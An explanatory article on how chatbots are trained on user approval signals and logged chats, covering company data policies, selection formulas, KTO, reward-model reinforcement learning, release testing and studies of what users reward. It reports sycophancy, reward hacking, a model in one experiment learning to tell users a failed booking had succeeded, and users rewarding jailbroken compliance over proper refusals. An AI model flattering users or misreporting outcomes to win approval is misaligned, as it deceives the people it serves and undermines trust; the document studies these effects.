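# Training chatbots on user approval: how ratings, retention and logged chats select model behavior

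## How do users' ratings and chats become training data?

Training on user approval means using people's reactions to a chatbot to train later versions of it. An approval signal is anything a user does that the company interprets as liking a reply, such as giving it a thumbs-up or a heart, choosing it over another answer, praising it, or coming back the next day. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Meta (Meta AI) all allow themselves to train on at least some of their users' conversations. OpenAI and Meta have also described how they use ratings in training.

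### From base model to released chatbot

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, engineers feed the model an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Meta says in an undated statement about its training data that the usual amount is trillions of tokens. The resulting base model can continue a recipe or a court judgment, but it makes a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

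Everything after that is called post-training, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's steps in order. Engineers first fine-tune the base model on a broad set of ideal replies, some written by people and some by existing models, until it answers in the same way.

The next stage works from scores instead of examples. People cannot score the millions of replies that training requires, so companies usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict how well a reply will do. Its training data often consist of pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a record of which one somebody preferred. The reward model gives each reply a number r, and a standard formula (the Bradley–Terry model) turns the difference between two numbers into a prediction:

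P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the predicted chance that A wins is about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices. When the data are single yes-or-no reactions, the reward model directly estimates the probability of a "yes". Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe such a model at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They labeled each logged reply 1 if a user had put a heart on it and 0 if not, then trained the reward model to predict the label from the conversation and the reply.

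Reinforcement learning uses the scores to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes replies to a prompt, the reward signals score them, and an update makes the higher-scoring replies more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many times. User approval is normally one signal among several. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave) and whether users like the reply. It says the relative weights of these signals shape the resulting behavior, but it does not give the weights.

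OpenAI then runs a candidate model on fixed sets of test questions, has experienced staff talk to it, and carries out safety evaluations. If the candidate still looks good, the company starts an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing it with the old one on measures such as thumbs up and down, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. User approval can therefore also influence which model is released, even if no ratings were used in training. In April 2025 OpenAI launched a GPT-4o update partly because of good A/B results, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users. A reward model can also replace part of the A/B test. Han and colleagues propose using one to score each candidate on a fixed set of prompts and holding back any candidate predicted to receive fewer hearts.

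After release, users have millions of conversations with the new model, which supply ratings and prompts for the next round of training. Engineers can reuse the prompts in reinforcement learning with new replies; Han and colleagues took some of their prompts from production traffic. The rounds can follow each other quickly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in just under a year, each with new post-training, and often combined many separately tested small changes into one update.

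### Kinds of approval signal

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are the most familiar explicit signal. They record a user's impression of one reply, usually within seconds of reading it. OpenAI considers a thumbs-down informative because it usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since the reply may have been correct, quick or funny, or may have told the user what they hoped to hear. A user who later discovers that the advice was wrong is unlikely to go back and change the rating.

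Emoji reactions have the same weaknesses and reflect feelings even more. Hearts on Meta AI are most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a chat warmly. A working spreadsheet formula probably gets few. Only about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, and when every other message is labeled 0, a contented user who never reacts gets the same label as an annoyed one.

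Side-by-side choices remove some of this noise. The user sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, so the topic, the user and their mood are the same for both. But the choice shows only which reply the user preferred, and both may be wrong. A user who skims may choose the reply that looks more thorough. The comparison also covers only a single turn, so it misses faults that appear only over weeks of use.

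Other signals come from what users write. "Perfect, thanks" suggests success, while "that's not what I asked" or a rephrased question suggests that the answer missed. A classifier can find these signals in ordinary logs, including those of users who never click a rating button. But the signals can mislead. Some people say thanks to end an unhelpful exchange, and some rephrase because they worded the question badly or because the answer made them curious. Even a very satisfied user may copy the answer and leave without replying. There is little public evidence on how much companies train on these signals. Han and colleagues mention the sentiment of the follow-up message as a possible signal, but they used heart reactions for training.

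Behavioral signals, such as whether a user continues the conversation or returns the next day, require no message from the user. Over longer periods, companies track retention, the share of users who come back after a given time. Everyone who uses the product generates this data, including people who would never rate anything, and returning takes more effort than tapping a rating. But these signals don't show why people stay or return. A long conversation can mean pleasure or a problem that the chatbot keeps failing to solve, and a daily visit can reflect usefulness, habit or dependence. It is also hard to determine which replies brought a user back if they read forty on Monday and returned on Tuesday. Han and colleagues warn that signals as long-term as retention, or as loosely tied to particular replies, can be much harder to model than reactions.

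Explicit and behavioral signals are somewhat correlated. In Meta's data, a rise of ten percentage points in a new user's first-day thumbs-up ratio went with 5 percent higher odds of being active in days 8 to 14. The same rise went with 8 percent higher odds for hearts and 7 percent lower odds for thumbs-down. The analysis controlled for factors such as the number of prompts on the first day, but these correlations don't show that better replies bring users back. People who like chatbots may both tap more hearts and return more often, whatever the replies are like.

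### Users and paid raters

Before companies collected preference data from their users at scale, most of it came from paid raters, and much of it still does. Training on this data is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The raters follow written guidelines, which can require them to mark down a confident error however well it reads, or to prefer a refusal when the request is dangerous. Typically, the rater did not write the prompt and has no use for the answer.

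Users wrote the prompt and want something from it, so they know things that no rater does, such as whether the code ran or whether the letter sounded like them. Han and colleagues argue for user feedback on the grounds that expert raters stand in for the real audience but may want different things than that audience does. But users follow no guidelines, nobody asks them to check facts before they react, and some rate in bad faith. They also judge a reply by what they wanted at that moment. People seldom put a heart on a reply that turns them down, so Meta's reward model sometimes marked down appropriate refusals.

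A single record can also combine a user's prompt with a trained reviewer's judgment. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, whose question-and-answer section is dated 26 October 2026, describes human reviewers who read some Gemini chats, judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google uses the suggestions to improve later replies.

### Prompts that change the behavior

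Users also influence which kinds of behavior get rated, because they write the prompts. Default behavior is what a model does when nothing in the conversation asks for anything special. For example, a typical chatbot asked for a pancake recipe lists ingredients and steps in a friendly, neutral tone. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025), OpenAI uses the related term "default personality" for ChatGPT's manner before a user customizes it, and concedes that one default cannot suit 500 million weekly users.

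In role-play, the user asks the model to speak as a character. Someone planning a children's party might ask for a recipe from a pirate cook, and the model gives the same recipe it otherwise would, but with talk of galleys and doubloons. The eliciting context is the part of a conversation that brings out behavior the model would not otherwise show. Here, it is the message that set up the pirate and any later messages that keep the role-play going. In a new chat without that message, the model gives the recipe without the pirate talk.

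A jailbreak is a user message written to get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, if a bookshop's chatbot has been trained never to give away the ending of a mystery, a customer jailbreaks it by disguising the question so well that it names the murderer. The disguised question is also an eliciting context, but here the developer had tried to prevent the behavior, whereas most developers are happy to have their models play pirates.

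An outcome filter is a training or release step that keeps whatever scored well on a result, regardless of how the result came about. Suppose a company keeps every chatbot recipe that earned a thumbs-up and trains the next model on the collection. The collection can include a recipe written in pirate talk because a parent asked for it, as well as one where the model slipped into pirate talk for no reason and the amused reader gave it a thumbs-up.

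Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user in ways that are untruthful or against the user's interests, as when a chatbot praises a pancake recipe that calls for a cup of salt. Reward hacking is scoring well on the training signal in ways the designers did not want, such as by asking for a thumbs-up at the end of every recipe.

What the next model learns from role-play and jailbreaks depends largely on what the company stores with the rating. If the record includes a user's request to talk like a pirate, the model can learn to do so when asked. From the reply alone, it can't learn that the pirate talk was requested. The companies' data policies partly specify what is stored.

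### What the companies state about chats and feedback

These policies mostly describe what a company may do. They rarely specify how many conversations the company uses, or in which stage of training.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, in the version of 13 March 2026, allows training on content from ChatGPT and the company's other services for individuals unless the user opts out. The opt-out applies to new conversations. OpenAI does not train on Temporary Chats or, by default, on business customers' data. The current help-center version, which shows no calendar date, adds that if a user who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation.

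Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, an undated page on its consumer products, states that when a user gives a thumbs rating, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, separated from the user's identity, and may train models on it. Anthropic excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user has copied it into the chat. It uses unrated chats and coding sessions to improve its models if the user allows it or has joined a testing program. It may also use chats that its systems flag for safety review, including to train the models that enforce its usage policy. It does not use incognito chats to improve Claude.

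Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that Anthropic previously trained on consumer chats only if users had switched the setting on, but that its August 2025 terms permitted training unless they switched it off. Anthropic later moved the change's effective date to 8 October 2025, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. For people who decline, the older 30-day retention period still applies to chats, but the five-year period applies to any feedback they send, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*.

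Google's main control is a setting called Keep activity. While it is on, Google uses chats to develop its services, including by training generative models. If the user turns it off, future chats do not train its models unless the user sends feedback. Google then collects the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including files and other content in them, and keeps reviewed material for up to three years. Temporary chats do not train its models. However, the Gemini settings do not control whether Google processes chats into anonymized data to improve its services.

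Under all three policies, a rating can thus add a conversation to the training data that would otherwise have been excluded. Among people who have opted out, the chats available for ordinary training are mainly those that users felt strongly enough to react to, and these are unlikely to be typical of the rest.

Meta offers less choice. Its undated training-data statement lists people's interactions with its AI features as a source that it adds to continuously. PolitiFact, a fact-checking outlet, reported in November 2025 that people who use the chatbot could not opt out. In the European Union, however, Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would send notifications with a link to an objection form, and it promised to honor objections. As for ratings, Naidu (2025) notes in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's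 December 2025 privacy policy covers the collection of prompts, responses and feedback given to its AI.

Meta's training-data statement contains no rule on whether the whole conversation is included with a user's reaction. For one reward model in research by Han and colleagues, each training example contained the reply, the prompt just before it and up to ten earlier turns. In a longer chat, the example would omit a role-play request made in the opening message, although later messages might still show that role-play was under way.

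## What does selecting on approval do to a model?

Suppose a company trains its next model only on the logged replies that users liked. How much that model differs from the current one depends on how often the current one gives each kind of reply and how often users like that kind. A short formula combines these two rates.

### The selection formula

Let x be a prompt, together with any earlier turns of the conversation, and let y be a reply to it. The current model gives that reply with probability p(y|x), and the company keeps it with probability a(x,y), which here is the chance that a user likes it. If the next model learns to reproduce the kept replies exactly, its probabilities are

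p_new(y|x) = p(y|x) · a(x,y) / A(x)

A(x) is the average approval rate for the prompt, the sum of p(y|x) · a(x,y) over all possible replies. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Replies with an approval rate above A(x) become more common, and those below it become rarer.

Brun and Sun (2026) analyze this rule, which they call success conditioning, in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*. When every outcome is either a success or a failure, the rule is an application of Bayes' rule. The new probability of a reply is the probability that the old model gave that reply, given that the user liked what they got. The formula doesn't include why the user liked it, so if users like an accurate answer and a flattering one equally often, the filter favors them equally.

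A behavior can also spread without being the thing that users like. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that training on a score makes a behavior more common when the behavior tends to occur in high-scoring replies. Similar algebra works for a simple filter. If a share s of the replies to a prompt show some behavior, and users like those replies at rate a₁ and the rest at rate a₀, one round changes the share by

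s · (1 − s) · (a₁ − a₀) / A(x)

A habit of ending with a joke will spread if the jokes happen to come with useful answers. If s is the share of replies that show a behavior, the factor s · (1 − s) is close to zero when nearly all replies or almost none show it. A single round then changes the share little unless replies with and without the behavior have very different approval rates.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) produced this kind of side effect in an image generator. In each round they generated 50,000 small pictures in ten categories, kept 2,500 using a scoring rule that stood in for human taste, and retrained the generator on those. When the score was an image classifier's confidence that a picture showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to airplanes, as expected. They then scored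 pictures by the classifier's confidence in any category. This rule was not meant to favor a category, but the classifier was more confident about some than others, and the categories' shares of the generated pictures became more and more unequal.

### A shift in the prompts

The filter also changes the mix of prompts the next model trains on. If prompt x makes up a share q(x) of the log and has approval rate A(x), its share of the kept set is q(x) · A(x) divided by the average approval rate across the log. Prompts with above-average approval therefore make up a larger share of the training data than of the log.

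Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, measured such a shift in a set of mathematics answers filtered for correctness instead of approval. The hardest problems were the largest group in the original collection. After filtering, 51.1 percent of them had no answers left, and answers to the hardest problems made up only 10.5 percent of the total.

In an invented example of the same effect with likes, 2 percent of a million replies come from role-play or jailbroken chats. Users like 1 percent of those replies and 0.1 percent of the rest.

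- Role-play and jailbroken chats: 20,000 replies, 200 likes
- All other chats: 980,000 replies, 980 likes

The role-play and jailbroken chats supply 200 of the 1,180 liked replies. That is about 17 percent, more than eight times their share of the log.

If the training records include the user's request for role-play, the model mainly gets more practice at answering such requests. Users still decide how often to make them, so the next model won't necessarily role-play in 17 percent of its conversations. The 17 percent also doesn't grow by itself from one round to the next, because users write new prompts each time.

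Engineers can correct the shift if they notice it. Tong and colleagues tried to collect the same number of correct answers for each problem by making more attempts at the hard ones. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), some developers keep only one reply per prompt. Equal quotas per prompt are less practical for user ratings, since a typical prompt has only one reply and one reader. A company could instead set quotas by type of conversation, for example by holding role-play to its 2 percent share of the log.

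### Repeated rounds

The filter's effect on how the model chooses between replies to the same prompt can compound. Each round multiplies the odds of one reply over another by the ratio of their approval rates. If those rates stay the same, then after k rounds the probability of reply y to prompt x is proportional to p(y|x) · a(x,y)^k, where p(y|x) is the reply's initial probability and a(x,y) is its approval rate.

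A second illustrative example shows how quickly filtering can change a model's behavior. Suppose the model complies with a certain request 5 percent of the time and otherwise refuses, and users like compliance 40 times as often as refusal. The odds of compliance start at 5 to 95. One full round of filtering raises them to 200 to 95, or about 68 percent. A second round raises them to 8,000 to 95, or about 99 percent.

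A lower starting probability delays this result but doesn't prevent it. If the model started out complying only once in 10,000 times, it would comply about 0.4 percent of the time after one round, 14 percent after two and 86 percent after three. But a reply that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. Brun and Sun prove that repeated filtering approaches the best result achievable with replies the original model could already give. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) contains an earlier convergence proof for the same kind of update.

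The ratio of approval rates matters more than the starting point. If users liked compliance only 10 percent more often than refusal, it would take 31 rounds for compliance to pass 50 percent. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) makes the more general point that training on successes gives the largest first-order improvement possible within a limit on how far the model may move. The data determine that limit, which allows larger changes when success depends more on which reply the model gave.

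### What weakens the effect in practice

The calculation assumes that the new model reproduces the kept replies exactly. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* and describe it as idealized. Real fine-tuning takes a limited number of small steps and often stops well short of a perfect match.

Liked replies are also rarely the only training data. In the second example, if they make up 20 percent of the data and the rest is a fixed set in which the model complies 5 percent of the time, compliance rises to about 18 percent after one round and levels off near 22 percent. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) describes such fixed data as an anchor that shrinks each update. Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar limit for data made of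 outputs that users pick from several options. When users choose between two outputs, the total drift stays below a fixed ceiling as long as the picked outputs make up less than half of the data.

Training on side-by-side choices changes a model more gradually, even without an anchor. When users pick one reply out of K, a single round can multiply a reply's probability by at most K, so with two replies, the probability of compliance can at most double. If compliance starts at 5 percent and users choose it over a refusal in 40 out of 41 comparisons, it rises to 9.5 percent after one round and passes 50 percent in the fourth.

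| Illustrative case | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users like compliance 40 times as often | 5% | 68% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Same ratio, rarer at the start | 0.01% | 0.4% | 14% | 86% |
| Users like compliance 1.1 times as often | 5% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| 40 times as often, liked replies are 20% of the data | 5% | 18% | 22% | 22% |
| Choices between two replies, compliance wins 40 of 41 mixed pairs | 5% | 9.5% | 18% | 32% |

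Approval rates may also change between rounds, since users can tire of a joke they once liked. Users also differ from each other. Falahati and colleagues model two groups with different tastes, where each selection follows one group's taste and always produces a winner. If the tastes are distinct enough, the model settles on a mixture of what the two groups like, roughly in proportion to how often each group chooses. With thumbs-up data, neither group is guaranteed a share of the likes. A group that rates generously supplies more of the kept replies, and over many rounds the formula favors whatever has the highest average approval.

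Finally, the formula treats every prompt separately and takes its approval rates as known. In a real log most prompts occur once, with one reply and at most one rating, so the model has to learn from similarities between conversations. This adds noise. It also means that what the model learns from one prompt can affect its replies to others, which the formula leaves out.

### Fine-tuning on liked replies

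Companies can train on approval in several ways, and fine-tuning on liked replies is the closest to the formula. Engineers collect replies that users liked, or generate several replies to each prompt and use a reward model to pick the best. They then train the chatbot to make the selected replies more likely, token by token.

A thumbs-down here only excludes the reply from training, so a reply that annoyed someone counts the same as one that nobody rated. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that training on positive examples alone is stable, whereas naively lowering the probability of negative ones can go on without limit and eventually ruin the model. They add that training on positive examples alone also keeps the new model closer to the one that wrote them, which limits progress until engineers collect new replies.

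The method is related to reinforcement learning but more conservative. For tasks where a reply either succeeds or fails, *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on the successful replies raises a lower bound on the success rate, while reinforcement learning aims to raise the success rate itself.

### KTO

Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a travel plan or a thumbs-down to a cover letter usually hasn't seen an alternative reply. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization for such data. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. It needs only a label of good or bad for each reply, and no separate reward model.

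For each rated reply, the method computes R, the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is to give that reply than a fixed reference model, usually the one from which training started. It compares R with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the new model has moved from the reference model overall. The value of the reply is then

- λ_D · σ(β(R − z)) if the user liked it
- λ_U · σ(β(z − R)) if the user disliked it

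where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training maximizes the average value, which means pushing liked replies above the reference point and disliked ones below it. A blunt change that raises a liked reply by moving the whole model also raises z, so it gains little.

The setting β controls how soon the value levels off. At β = 0.1, a common choice, a liked reply with R − z = 50 affects training only about one thirty-eighth as much as a reply at the reference point. KTO therefore has little effect on the model when an example is already clearly learned or strongly contradicts what the model has learned. This second effect helps if the label was a mistake, but the model may also fail to learn something difficult and true.

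The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of likes and dislikes. With ten dislikes for every like, Ethayarajh and colleagues would count each like 10 to 15 times as heavily as a dislike. In one test they discarded up to 90 percent of the liked replies, and the resulting model still outperformed one trained by a popular alternative method on the full set of pairs. When people disagree about two replies and the weights are equal, a KTO update favors the reply the majority prefers.

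In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what thumbs ratings can do to a model. They took a small Llama model with safety training and retrained it with KTO over repeated rounds, using ratings from other language models that played the users. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, a booking tool failed and simulated users tended to react badly when told about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. These users gave exploitable feedback by design, so the experiment shows how quickly a model can learn to exploit such feedback, but not how common such feedback is among real people. A form of fine-tuning on the best conversations gave similar results in preliminary tests, which suggests that KTO itself was not the cause.

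### Reinforcement learning with a reward model

A reward model can score replies that no user rated. Engineers normally choose the prompts for reinforcement learning, so popular conversations do not automatically make up more of this training. They may still dominate the ratings the reward model learned from.

The usual goal is to maximize the average score r(x,y) minus a penalty, which is β times the distance between the new model and the starting model. The measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every reply with the same probability. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the model that achieves this goal exactly:

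p_best(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is the same as the filter's, except that exp(r/β) replaces the approval rate. If the score is the logarithm of the approval rate and β is 1, the two formulas are identical.

β sets how much extra score it takes to justify moving away from the starting model. In the compliance example, a 40-fold difference in approval corresponds to a score difference of about 3.7. With β = 1, compliance goes from 5 to 68 percent, as in one round of filtering. With β = 0.5 it reaches 99 percent, as in two rounds, while β = 2 holds it to 25 percent. Ferbach and colleagues found the same correspondence for users who pick from a very large set of outputs: t rounds of retraining on their picks equal reinforcement learning with β = 1/t.

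The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. If the score is the approval rate itself, and users like compliance 1 percent of the time and refusal 0.025 percent of the time, the two scores differ by less than 0.01, which would change almost nothing at β = 1. If a safety score is added, a large enough score for the refusal would cancel the advantage that compliance gets from user approval.

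With no penalty, the best solution is to give the highest-scoring reply every time. Korbak and colleagues point to earlier work on translation, summarization and dialogue in which training for reward alone made text less fluent and less varied. But real training runs do not reach the optimum, and engineers can limit drift by stopping early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has drifted a chosen distance. In the experiments it cites, the penalty led to a higher score from the reward model at the same distance but no improvement on the true objective.

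The same formula applies to errors in the reward model. Shapira and colleagues found that on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, public reward models gave a higher average score to replies that endorsed a user's factual mistake than to replies that corrected it. They then generated several replies to each prompt and picked the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more candidates increased sycophancy on the prompts where endorsements scored higher and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

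### Release decisions as a filter

A company also selects on approval when it decides which model to ship. Daniel Paleka, an AI safety researcher, argues that this resembles a step of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. When rewards are 0 or 1, REINFORCE makes a reply more likely after a 1 and changes nothing after a 0. Similarly, a company might test an update on some of its users, ship it if retention holds up and otherwise discard it. Over many updates, this would select for changes that keep people coming back, whether through better answers, flattery or a habit of ending every reply with another question.

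Paleka infers that retention and engagement are probably the main measures in such tests, because they are easier to measure than helpfulness and more closely tied to revenue. OpenAI, for example, uses a wider set of measures. The argument does not depend on retention being the only measure, but selection for retention weakens as a company gives more weight to other measures.

The comparison with REINFORCE is loose in one respect. REINFORCE rewards a particular reply and makes that reply more likely. In a release test, the engineers have already decided what to change, often for unrelated reasons, and users' behavior only helps decide whether to keep the change. Paleka's other comparison, with evolution, fits better because the changes come from elsewhere and the test determines which ones survive.

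The number of decisions is also small. A yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit of information, enough to choose between two equally likely options, and less than half a bit if nine out of ten candidates pass. If each of OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o involved one such decision, together they would carry at most five bits, enough to single out one model from 32. Separate tests of the smaller changes inside each update would add more. A log of a million replies, 0.1 percent of them liked, can carry up to about 11,000 bits. Paleka considers the total pressure from A/B tests low and doubts that it had played a major role in shaping models by the time he wrote.

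Each decision also covers several differences at once. A candidate may be faster, more accurate and more flattering than the current model, but the test gives only one overall result. Suppose half of all candidates are unusually flattering, the company tests two and ships the winner, and a flattering candidate beats a plain one 60 percent of the time. The chance that the shipped model is flattering rises only from 50 to 55 percent.

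Weak selection can still matter when it favors the same traits as training. If engineers have already trained a candidate on user ratings, a release test based on similar signals is unlikely to catch a fault that users enjoy. A/B results favored the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The pressure could also grow as testing becomes easier, and Paleka points to OpenAI's September 2025 purchase of Statsig, a company that runs such tests. Screening candidates with a reward model, as Han and colleagues propose, would remove the need to show each one to users first. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates this way would apply up to ten bits of selection per release instead of one.

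## What do users reward when they approve of a reply?

How much an outcome filter changes a model depends on which replies get more approval. Researchers have measured this in public chat logs, by looking for praise or complaints in the user's next message, and in datasets of choices between replies to the same prompt.

### How often users praise a reply

Much of the evidence comes from two chat logs. WildChat contains conversations from people who used OpenAI's GPT models for free in exchange for sharing their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M (LMSYS) comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) note in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that WildChat is closer to everyday use, while LMSYS contains more edge cases and ill-defined tasks.

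Users rarely praise a reply in writing. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82 percent expressed no opinion of the previous reply, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. Liu and colleagues labeled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. Their broader definition of negative feedback included rephrasing a question or asking for a missing detail. Praise was still rare, so small differences in who gives it can shift the mix of prompts that a filter keeps.

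Automatic labels also introduce errors. On the hand-labeled conversations, the classifier Liu and colleagues used for their larger analysis chose correctly between positive, negative and no feedback only 55 percent of the time. Random errors usually make groups look more alike, so praised and unpraised conversations may differ more than measured.

### Approval of harmful replies

To see which requests lead to praise, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 user messages from each log whose replies drew praise, 1,000 whose replies drew complaints and 1,000 at random. They scored the messages with Perspective, an automatic tool that rates how toxic a text is. In both logs, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the random ones. When they read examples, the researchers found that users tended to praise the model for answering an inappropriate request instead of refusing it.

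They also rated how specific, complex and demanding the prompts were. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise had the lowest average quality, and many were jailbreak attempts in which users praised the model for complying to encourage it to go further. Such praise signals approval, but it also becomes part of the prompt for the model's next reply. A company that counts it as satisfaction would mistake a jailbreaking tactic for a judgment of quality.

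The same study provides evidence that users do not simply reward compliance and punish refusal. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality, which suggests that people were praising good answers to concrete, difficult requests. Most complaints were about unsatisfactory answers. Refusals made up about 2.5 percent of replies in LMSYS and less than 1 percent in WildChat, and these rates did not vary meaningfully with the kind of feedback.

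This last comparison could detect only a large difference between groups, however, because a sample of 1,000 replies contains about 25 refusals in LMSYS and fewer than ten in WildChat. Users may also leave without comment after a refusal, and then the log contains no feedback on it.

Side-by-side votes show a much stronger effect. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for the traits that separate winning replies from losing ones in seven preference datasets. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired replies and had a language model describe each difference in words. They then estimated how each difference related to people's choices, controlling for length. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding.

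Among Arena voters, replies that refused the request had a win rate 31 percentage points lower, the largest effect found in that dataset. In the examples where this trait was strongest, one reply correctly refused a toxic request while the other often contained unsafe material, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one. Avoiding sexual role-play or descriptions lowered the win rate by 14 points. That effect remained after the researchers removed every comparison in which either reply refused, so a general dislike of refusals doesn't fully explain it.

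Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which contains choices by paid crowdworkers, shows the opposite preference. Replies that engaged with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing had a win rate 14 points lower. The preferences probably differ because users and paid raters have different roles. A developer who mixes the two datasets gives the reward model contradictory examples of how to handle dangerous requests.

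Arena votes are also used to rank models publicly, so the preference can affect which models look best as well as what they learn. When Movva and colleagues reversed the votes against proper refusals and recalculated the ratings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. The ratings of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points.

Some traits in these datasets strongly predict which replies people prefer but have little to do with why they prefer them. In Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries, replies that stressed environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Most of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left, and the examples suggest that they hadn't asked about sustainability. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to give replies about sustainability lower scores,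 even when a user asks about it.

### The effect of 572 labels

Peng and colleagues tested how much complaints about refusals can distort a reward model. They sorted follow-up messages from WildChat into five levels of satisfaction, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and dropped the neutral level. They then trained two versions of a reward model, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on the remaining replies, about 186,000 in total, each scored from 1 to 4.

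Because praise was scarce, they also looked for approval that users had not stated. They counted a relevant follow-up question as a sign of positive engagement. They also relabeled about 12,310 neutral examples as positive because the user had expressed approval nearby in the same conversation, on a similar topic.

Some users had complained when the model properly refused a sensitive request, which gave a good reply a bad score. The researchers also used a language model to find these cases among the complaints, and corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3 percent of the data.

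They then ran an ablation, retraining without one step to see what that step contributed. They tested the 4-billion-parameter reward model on pairs of replies, where it should score the refusal higher for harmful requests and the helpful answer higher for harmless ones.

| Training data | Prefers the refusal to a harmful request | Prefers the answer to a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.4% | 72.0% |
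| Without corrected refusal labels | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the relabeled neutral examples | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either step | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the corrections, the reward model scored the unsafe answer higher in more than 70 percent of the harmful cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its accuracy on harmless requests rose to 97 percent because it had come to score answers higher in general, not because it had become better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Its average over the two tests fell from about 81 to 63 percent. With the full method, the model still scored a needless refusal higher in 28 percent of the harmless cases.

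When the researchers left out the corrections, accuracy on ordinary chat, mathematics and code changed by no more than one percentage point, so a developer who tested only those subjects would have missed the problem.

Such a small number of labels probably mattered because refusals were rare. If less than 1 percent of the 186,000 replies were refusals, as in the WildChat samples that Liu and colleagues studied, the data would contain fewer than 1,860 of them. The 572 corrected labels would then cover at least 30 percent of the refusals available to train the reward model. Other changes to the data also affected the model's safety judgments. Its accuracy on harmful requests fell to 68.3 percent when the researchers left out the relabeled neutral examples, which they had not chosen on the basis of safety.

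Movva and colleagues obtained a similar result on Arena votes. A reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9 percent on a safety test where guessing would score 25 percent. After they reversed the 1,000 votes that most strongly favored an unsafe reply over a refusal, the score rose to 46.2 percent, with no measurable loss on other subjects.

A reward model trained on uncorrected user feedback will probably score proper refusals too low, given these experiments and the bias against refusals in Meta's heart-based reward model. How much this would change a chatbot depends on the other signals in its training, such as a separate safety score.

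### Agreement with the user

The early evidence on sycophancy came from paid raters. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from the HH-RLHF dataset on 23 traits, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those traits. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also raised a reply's chance of being chosen, and no single trait changed that chance by more than about six percentage points.

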